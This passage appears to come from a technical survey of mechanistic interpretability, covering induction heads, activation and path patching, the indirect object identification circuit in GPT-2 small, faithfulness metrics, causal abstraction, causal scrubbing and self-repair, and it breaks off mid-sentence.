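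In the Pythia models, a set of language models with public checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. They did not test this by blocking induction heads during training, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared, so induction may matter more early in training than ablations of the finished model suggest.

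### Hierarchical structure in the data

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, March 2026) proposes a common origin for induction heads, function vectors and self-repair (where later parts of a network make up for an ablated part). It traces all three to text with hidden structure at more than one level. A document might have an overall topic, each section a subtopic that depends on it, and each word a probability that depends on both.

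To predict such text well, a model has to infer the topic from separate sections. If the sections are independent once the topic is known, their evidence adds up:

log P(topic given text) = log P(topic) + evidence from section 1 + evidence from section 2 + … − a constant

Rohweder and colleagues identify induction heads with the retrieval of this evidence and function vectors with the resulting estimate of the topic. They attribute self-repair to the overlap between sections, which allows evidence from one head to replace missing evidence from another. The mathematics establishes that a good predictor must combine the evidence, but not that a transformer must do so by matching and copying tokens. The argument for self-repair also needs extra assumptions, including the strong one that a redundant part's contribution averages roughly zero once the other parts are known, even though the part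 is supposed to help.

Their first experiment used six-layer transformers and 128-token sequences, each divided into 16 segments. In the hierarchical data, one of four hidden states applied to the whole sequence and influenced each segment's hidden state. The flat data had segment states and similar surface statistics but no shared state. Across ten pairs of training runs, induction scores, function-vector scores and self-repair between heads were close to zero with flat data and much higher with hierarchical data. The average differences were between 1.8 and 4.5 times the standard deviation across pairs. Self-repair between whole layers showed a weaker difference, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

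In the second experiment, Rohweder and colleagues trained two 17-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. One learned from an artificial grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences. The other learned from n-gram text, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. In the grammar model, induction heads appeared sharply at around 6,000 steps, and function vectors strengthened at about the same time, without the long delay seen in Pythia. The n-gram model developed none of the three phenomena. OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, showed induction heads and self-repair, but the researchers did not measure function vectors in it because that would have taken too much computation.

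Induction heads can form without hierarchy, contrary to their conclusion that it is absolutely necessary for these phenomena. The Markov chains that Edelman and colleagues used have no sections or subtopics, and transformers trained on them still formed statistical induction heads. Each sequence has its own set of probabilities, which the network must learn from the context. Similarly, each document in the grammar makes different words common, while the n-gram text follows the same probabilities throughout. The flat version in the first experiment likewise removed the only thing that a sequence's segments had in common. Both comparisons therefore fit a simpler explanation, that induction heads form when earlier parts of a sequence contain information about later parts that the network could not have stored in its weights.

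## From 2022: Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Olsson and colleagues could search for induction heads because they already knew which attention pattern to look for. For most behaviours, researchers have no such pattern to start from, and any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads might be involved. Activation patching narrows the search by swapping activations, usually one at a time, between runs on two prompts.

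### Three runs

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" as the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". The procedure has three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a single head's output, with its saved clean value.

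Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the improvement by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 75%

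Repeating the patched run for every head shows which heads matter. The shares they restore don't have to add up to 100%. For example, if an early head acts only through a later one, patching either may restore the same 75%.

The method has several origins. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, 2020) borrowed it from causal inference, where researchers measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables to study gender bias in language models. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2021) swapped activations in models that judge how two sentences are logically related, and checked whether the answers changed as they would if the model followed a proposed algorithm. Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual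 Associations in GPT*, 2022) applied patching to factual recall. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject, and found that the decisive activations were in middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

### Noising and denoising

Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can therefore find different parts of the network.

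Suppose parts A and B feed part C, and only C affects the output. A and B are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one.

| How C works | Method | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both A and B | noising | breaks behaviour | breaks behaviour | breaks behaviour |
| needs both A and B | denoising | no effect | no effect | restores behaviour |
| needs either A or B | noising | no effect | no effect | breaks behaviour |
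| needs either A or B | denoising | restores behaviour | restores behaviour | restores behaviour |

Noising alone would miss A and B whenever one can stand in for the other, and denoising alone would miss them whenever C needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on three tasks, circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful than circuits of the same size found by noising or by both methods together.

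Sufficiency can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". All the information passes through the neuron, so its clean activation already contains the result of the head's work. Denoising the neuron alone therefore restores the answer, even though the neuron does only part of the task.

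Neither method finds parts that behave identically on both prompts. A head that raises the logits of all names does the same thing whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", so patching between these prompts will not reveal it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of everything after it. If the answer changes, the head may have acted through a particular later head or affected the logits directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It measures the effect of one part, the sender, on another, the receiver:

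1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the new prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, recompute the MLP layers, and save the value the receiver would have computed.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver that saved value and computing everything after it as usual.

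The change in the logit difference on the last run measures the connection. The receiver can be the logits or a later head's queries, keys or values. Freezing the other heads isolates the edge between two heads, though that edge includes any route through the MLP layers between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

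### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the Mary prompt. They wrote 15 sentence templates, each with two versions that swap the order of the first two names, and filled them with names, places and objects that are single tokens. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. For the new prompts in path patching, they used the same three-name sentences from which they computed the averages for mean ablation.

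The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records which word came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the position of the repeated name |
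| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | also marks that position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | copies names after ablation of the name movers |

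At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads record where "John" appeared before. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") move this information to the final "to". There it changes the name movers' queries, so they attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name.

Wang and colleagues found these steps in reverse order. They first patched the path from each head to the logits. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, applied each head's output-value (OV) matrix, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

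Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. Replacing these heads' contribution made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be sending the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the place where this name came before"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reversed the position information but kept the repeated name the same. Substituting random names removed the name information but kept the positions. A simple sum fits the results well:

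logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when its information is unchanged and −1 when it is reversed. The name variable is 0 when the name is random. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, since adding words to the start of the sentence made almost no difference.

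The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did, while altering the name in their outputs had less than 8% of the effect. Induction heads usually raise the logit of the token they attend to, which here is "went". In this circuit, later heads unexpectedly use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

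They also did not explain the MLP layers. The model could still do the task after they ablated any one of these layers except the first. But ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

### Repetition or recency

The circuit suggests that GPT-2 small detects which name is repeated, not simply which is most recent. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that the correct name also appears twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Reliance on recency alone would not explain this drop, because "John" is still the most recent name. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause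 the errors.

This supports the repetition explanation, but in the harder sentences, discarding every repeated name would leave no answer. The model still favored the right name in 77% of those sentences, so it must have used other information.

### Backup and negative heads

When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, an example of the self-repair that later researchers studied. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using an arbitrary cut-off for the size of their effect. Only four closely resemble the ordinary name movers. Of the rest, two attend equally to both names, one attends mainly to the first "John", and one attends to the second.

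The two negative name movers also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model slightly less confident, which could reduce its average loss over many texts because confident wrong predictions have a high loss.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to check the circuit as a whole. Let G be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything left out.

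Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model:

|F(G) − F(C)| should be small

For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is why the circuit is often described as 87% faithful.

A faithful circuit may still be missing something. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either will score perfectly alone. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit:

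|F(C without K) − F(G without K)| should be small

If K is the whole circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of C, but G still works by using the other circuit, so the test reveals the omission. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that added heads one by one to maximize the difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the test. The sets that made it fail mixed heads from several classes, so they did not show what was missing.

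Minimality requires every head to be useful in some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large

Removing the three other S-inhibition heads leaves a logit difference of 0.92, and removing head 7.9 as well lowers it to 0.24. That change of 0.68 is 19% of the full model's score. Every head produced a change of at least 1% on this test, though some backup heads barely did.

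A comparison circuit shows that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. It had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads readily showed that it was incomplete. Under the one-by-one search, however, it did about as badly as the full 26-head circuit.

### Scores above 1

The 87% figure is a plain ratio of logit differences. Many later papers use a normalised score, which Mueller and colleagues adopted from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

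faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, usually the logit difference, and m(∅) is its value after ablating every part. If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit 2.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model.

The score can exceed 1 because some parts of a model reduce the logit difference. Suppose the fully ablated model scores 0, helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference, and negative heads subtract 2, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads then scores 5/3, or about 1.67. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for easily misread sentences reached 3.48. That circuit already included strong negative parts, so the excess must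 come from leaving out weaker negative parts below the cut-off, or from ablation changing how the remaining parts behave.

A perfect score can hide the same problem. In the example, a circuit scores exactly 1 if its helpful heads add only 3, even though it omits helpful heads worth 2 and every negative head. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures completeness by scoring everything outside the circuit, which here would give (2 − 2)/3 = 0, as if nothing were missing. When heads' effects add up like this, Wang and colleagues' completeness test also gives 0 for every set K. To find the missing heads, a researcher would have to examine the heads outside the circuit one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes strongly negative connections for completeness.

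Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two different aims, to find parts that improve performance and to find every part that affects it. They therefore take a separate measurement for each aim from a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform well, and it keeps growing when faithfulness exceeds 1. The area between the curve and 1 grows when faithfulness departs from 1 in either direction, so it suits a researcher who wants the model's whole algorithm. *Query Circuits* (2025) similarly penalises departures in either direction when scoring circuits for individual prompts, and its score can't go above 1. Neither paper's measures detect helpful and negative heads that cancel out.

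### The test affects the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-evaluated the same 26-head circuit with small changes to the method. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the faithfulness score, as did ignoring the token positions the circuit specified. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

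The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after taking the ratio. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so 87% describes the circuit's average behaviour better than its behaviour on any one sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work suggesting that different prompts for this task may use different circuits.

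How researchers corrupt the input affects which parts of the network they find. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise, the method Meng and colleagues used, with swapping in a similar word, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. Noise also produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was not prominent with word swaps.

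Noise may disrupt the mechanism the researcher wants to study. On clean indirect-object sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values brought back the full logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps where possible, because they keep the prompt similar to the model's usual input.

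The results also depend on which words are changed. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers under most of the measures, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" to random names revealed all three with almost every method.

Measuring probability can also hide a negative head. After a word swap, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03. A negative head can't push it below zero, so its largest possible effect was −0.03, barely enough to stand out from the variation between heads. Zhang and Nanda missed negative head 11.10 when they measured probability, but found it when they used the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but warn that it can produce false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit and appear to help. Checking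 the two logits separately guards against this.

### Whether a head's effect carries over

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally can't test whether a head's effect would stay the same after another head had changed. For example, if patching a name mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, that measurement generally can't establish whether the effect would still be 0.5 after an S-inhibition head had changed. This matters because circuit explanations often reuse measurements of single heads.

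Let a be the earlier head's output and b the later head's, each reduced to one number. Suppose that b normally equals ma + c, and that a₀ is the clean value of a. Now add this term to any explanation of the output:

(a − a₀) × (b − ma − c)

Patching only the later head leaves a at a₀, so the first bracket is zero. Patching only the earlier head lets the later one recompute, so the second bracket is zero. The explanations with and without the term therefore give the same predictions for every single-head patch, but different ones when a researcher sets both heads at once.

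Kadu and colleagues tested this on the connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover in GPT-2 small. They changed the S-inhibition head, then compared the logit difference when the name mover was held at its clean output and when it was held at a replacement output. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. On this connection, at least, the effect measured for a single head remained a good estimate after the other head changed. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

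## From 2022: Testing whether a network uses the proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues checked their 26-head circuit by ablating everything else and comparing logit differences. This tests whether the circuit contains the right heads, but not whether the researchers described each head's role correctly, because a wrong description wouldn't change the score. To test the descriptions, researchers have to predict what the network will output if they swap particular activations, and then make the swap.

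### Matching an algorithm to a network

Suppose a network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses this example to test a simple algorithm:

s = x + y, then output = s + z

The network might work this way, or it might add y and z first. Both would give the same answers.

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between an algorithm and a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which a researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no overlaps, and may leave some neurons unassigned. A rule translates the activations of each set into a value of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

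The change is usually an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the proposed algorithm predicts the network's output. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, replacing s with its source value, 9, gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the base input but replaces the activations that supposedly hold s with those from the source run. If the network uses the algorithm, it should also output 12.

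This particular swap can't tell the two procedures apart. If those activations really hold y + z, the network will output 1 + 11, which is also 12. Other sources do separate them:

| Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network that stores x + y | Network that stores y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 1, 3) | 11 | 11 | 5 |

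Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On these four swaps, the first network scores 100% and the second 50%. Over all one million ordered pairs of inputs, the second would score 6.7%, because its output is right only when x and z change by the same amount. The score therefore depends heavily on which swaps the researcher tries. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm, though a different algorithm might also get a perfect score.

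Real networks rarely match a proposed algorithm perfectly. The 2021 paper tested networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, using 1,000 examples and every ordered pair of them. For each variable, the researchers looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. They required at least one swap in the group to change the answer, because a swap that should change nothing is an easy test. A network based on BERT, a language model from Google, matched the algorithm on sizeable groups for almost every variable, while a weaker network of an older type matched it on much smaller groups. Probes detected one of the variables at nearly every location in the BERT network, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the expected way.

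### Learning where a variable is stored

One neuron may hold parts of several variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" when both are 1. Two neurons store the pair (a, b) rotated by 20 degrees. They hold 0.94 and −0.34 when (a, b) is (1, 0), and 0.34 and 0.94 when it is (0, 1).

Suppose a researcher wants to keep a from the first input and take b from the second. Both would then be 1, so the answer should be "true". Swapping the second neuron's value makes both neurons 0.94. Undoing the rotation shows that this corresponds to a = 0.56 and b = 1.20, and the network outputs "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the second coordinate and then restores the rotation, the result is exactly a = 1 and b = 1.

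Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the rotation:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and save the activations at one location.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them without changing lengths or angles.
3. Replace a chosen group of the base's coordinates with the source's, and leave the other coordinates alone.
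4. Reverse the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust the matrix. The network's own weights stay fixed.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one group of coordinates for each variable and another for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

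The original paper found perfect alignments on two small tasks. In the first, the network judged whether objects were equal, and its equality variable couldn't be broken down into representations of the objects. In the second, the network judged whether one word's meaning implies another's, and the proposed variable consisted of representations of the individual words. A perfect alignment at one level therefore doesn't rule out a different structure beneath it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, and found that a simple, readable algorithm described how it solved a numerical reasoning problem. The alignment still held when the researchers changed the inputs and instructions.

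### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a researcher's account of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the account is right. It makes as many of these swaps as the account allows, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network does.

One test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to the researchers' account, two heads (1.0 and 2.0) check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. A third head (2.1) checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner, which is the same as the nesting depth never going below zero. Only these three heads pass important information directly to the output. A single scrubbed run could go like this:

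1. Draw a reference string, such as "(())", which is balanced and passes both checks.
2. For heads 1.0 and 2.0, draw another string that gives the same result on the counting check. The string "())(" will do, although it is unbalanced.
3. For head 2.1, draw a string that gives the same result on the depth check. The string "((()" will do, although it has too many open brackets.
4. For everything else that feeds the output, use activations from a random string.
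5. If the account also covers how the heads get their information, repeat the procedure on their inputs, and continue back to the start of the network.
6. Combine the activations and compare the output with the reference string's label.

Here the network should answer "balanced", even though the important activations come from two unbalanced strings. Averaging the loss over many such runs gives the scrubbed loss, which Redwood's researchers turned into a percentage:

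loss recovered = (baseline − scrubbed loss) / (baseline − original loss)

The baseline is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with shuffled labels. The high-level claims about the bracket model recovered 88% to 93% of the loss, and a more detailed version recovered 72%.

The 72% figure makes the result look better than it is unless the raw loss is reported with it. The scrubbed loss was 1.22, but a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true proportion in the data, would have a loss of only 0.573. The percentage is high because it is measured against the loss from pairing the model's outputs with shuffled labels, which is huge because the model is very confident. The scrubbed outputs probably still contain useful information, since making them less confident would lower the loss a lot.

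Scrubbing is also weaker than causal abstraction in that, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs count as equivalent and never sets one of the algorithm's variables to a new value. For example, scrubbing can't distinguish the hypothesis that a head detects "equal counts" from the hypothesis that it detects "unequal counts", because both sort the strings into the same two groups. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. A vague hypothesis also passes easily because it allows few swaps. Averaging the loss can hide errors that raise it on some inputs and lower it on others, though comparing the loss input by input would reveal them.

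### What an ablation tests

Miller and colleagues found that small changes to the ablation method moved the faithfulness score of the indirect object circuit from below 87% to well over 100%, so it's unclear which score describes the circuit.

The best reply is to decide exactly what is being claimed before choosing the ablation. Redwood Research argues that people who call a part unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network could do without it entirely. Replacing those activations with ones from a random input tests exactly this, because it keeps their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation change more than that connection, so they test a slightly different network. By the same reasoning, a researcher who claims that particular edges matter at particular token positions should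 ablate the other edges at those positions, not whole heads. The ablation method is therefore part of the claim, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if they use the same method.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a search over directions can find one that the network doesn't normally use, even though patching along it changes the output as predicted.

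A network with three hidden neurons illustrates their argument. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The network therefore outputs x, and only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also holds x but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it were not always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the place where x is stored would also give 5, but this patch left the third neuron unchanged and instead used the difference in the first neuron to activate the second.

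Removing the first neuron, which nothing later in the network uses, from the direction exposes the problem. Only the second neuron remains, and patching it does nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues reported similar illusions in language models, on indirect object identification and factual recall.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition is too broad, because it would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the cases in language models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network still shows that a successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses a direction. Researchers disagree about how often swaps mislead in this way in practice. They can check for it by removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read and testing whether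 the effect remains.

### Maps that do the work themselves

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any function.

Different inputs usually produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and then produce new activations that lead to the required output. The network then matches the algorithm because of a computation inside the map. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

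Restricting the map to a rotation, as distributed alignment search originally did, prevents most of this, because a rotation can't do much computation of its own. Assigning whole neurons or heads to each variable is stricter still. But both restrictions assume something about how networks store information. A rotation may miss a variable stored in a nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra flexibility to allow. Testing the same kind of map on an untrained network is a useful control. If it scores equally well there, the score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

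### Self-repair

Ablation can also fail because the network compensates. Suppose an output is 3 whenever part A or part B is active, and 0 otherwise. Both parts may always be active, or B may be a backup that becomes active only when A stops working.

| Intervention | Output if both are always active | Output if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| ablate A | 3 | 3 |
| ablate B | 3 | 3 |
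| ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| ablate A, hold B at its original value | 3 | 0 |

In both cases, ablating either part alone makes both look unimportant. Holding B at its original value while ablating the other part exposes a backup, because B can't switch on, but it doesn't help if B was already active. Only ablating both parts together reveals their importance in both cases.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair also happens between whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious explanation for why backups develop.

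Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of the repair happens without backup heads, because the last normalisation step divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step enlarges the contributions of the remaining components. Unchanged performance after an ablation is therefore only weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, although lost performance is good evidence that it does.

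### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* distinguishes three ways in which parts of a network can feed a later part. In an AND gate, the later part needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so the inputs are redundant. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share, so noising and denoising both find its edges. The researchers therefore label an edge ADDER if both methods find it, AND if only noising does, and OR if only denoising does.

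The paper's toy circuit has six edges. Two parts feed an AND gate, two others feed an OR gate, and an ADDER gate combines the results. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output has five edges, because the OR gate needs only one of its inputs. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard backups. The smallest circuit whose removal disables the behaviour also has five edges, but it leaves out one of the AND gate's edges instead.

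The researchers tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two edges into the same part, 30 times for each part. For AND gates, cutting one edge changed the output about as much as cutting two. For OR gates, cutting one edge had little effect, and for ADDER gates, cutting two edges had a clearly larger effect than cutting one. OR gates typically connected backup paths with the same function, while AND gates often joined paths whose functions were different but all necessary.

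The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, it will include some ADDER edges that denoising left out, and these will be labelled AND. The researchers keep the two numbers roughly equal, which reduces the problem but assumes that both searches should keep the same number of edges.

### Scoring parts in groups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that measures parts in groups. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14 because of self-repair. When the researchers also held downstream parts at their original values, the primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which fits the roles Wang and colleagues gave them.

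Testing every possible group of heads would take far too long, so the program JuntaLearner gives each head an adjustable chance of inclusion. It draws groups using these chances, patches each group, and uses gradients to adjust the chances in favour of the groups with the largest effects. It starts with large groups, which can reveal effects that need several heads, and then shrinks them to separate the important heads from the rest.

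The team compared it with other methods on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, "removal" measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is patched, and "specificity" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. All the scores give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
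| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the average gain over patching single heads is tiny. Speed is a clearer advantage on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching.

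Holding downstream heads fixed, which corrected the ranking of the name movers, didn't help consistently either. Fixing all of them lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but on Qwen3 it improved specificity and lowered the other two. Starting with large groups of heads and shrinking them improved every score on all three models compared with training on single heads throughout. Interactions between heads clearly matter, but no single correction for them works in every model.

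### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score such as 87% has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

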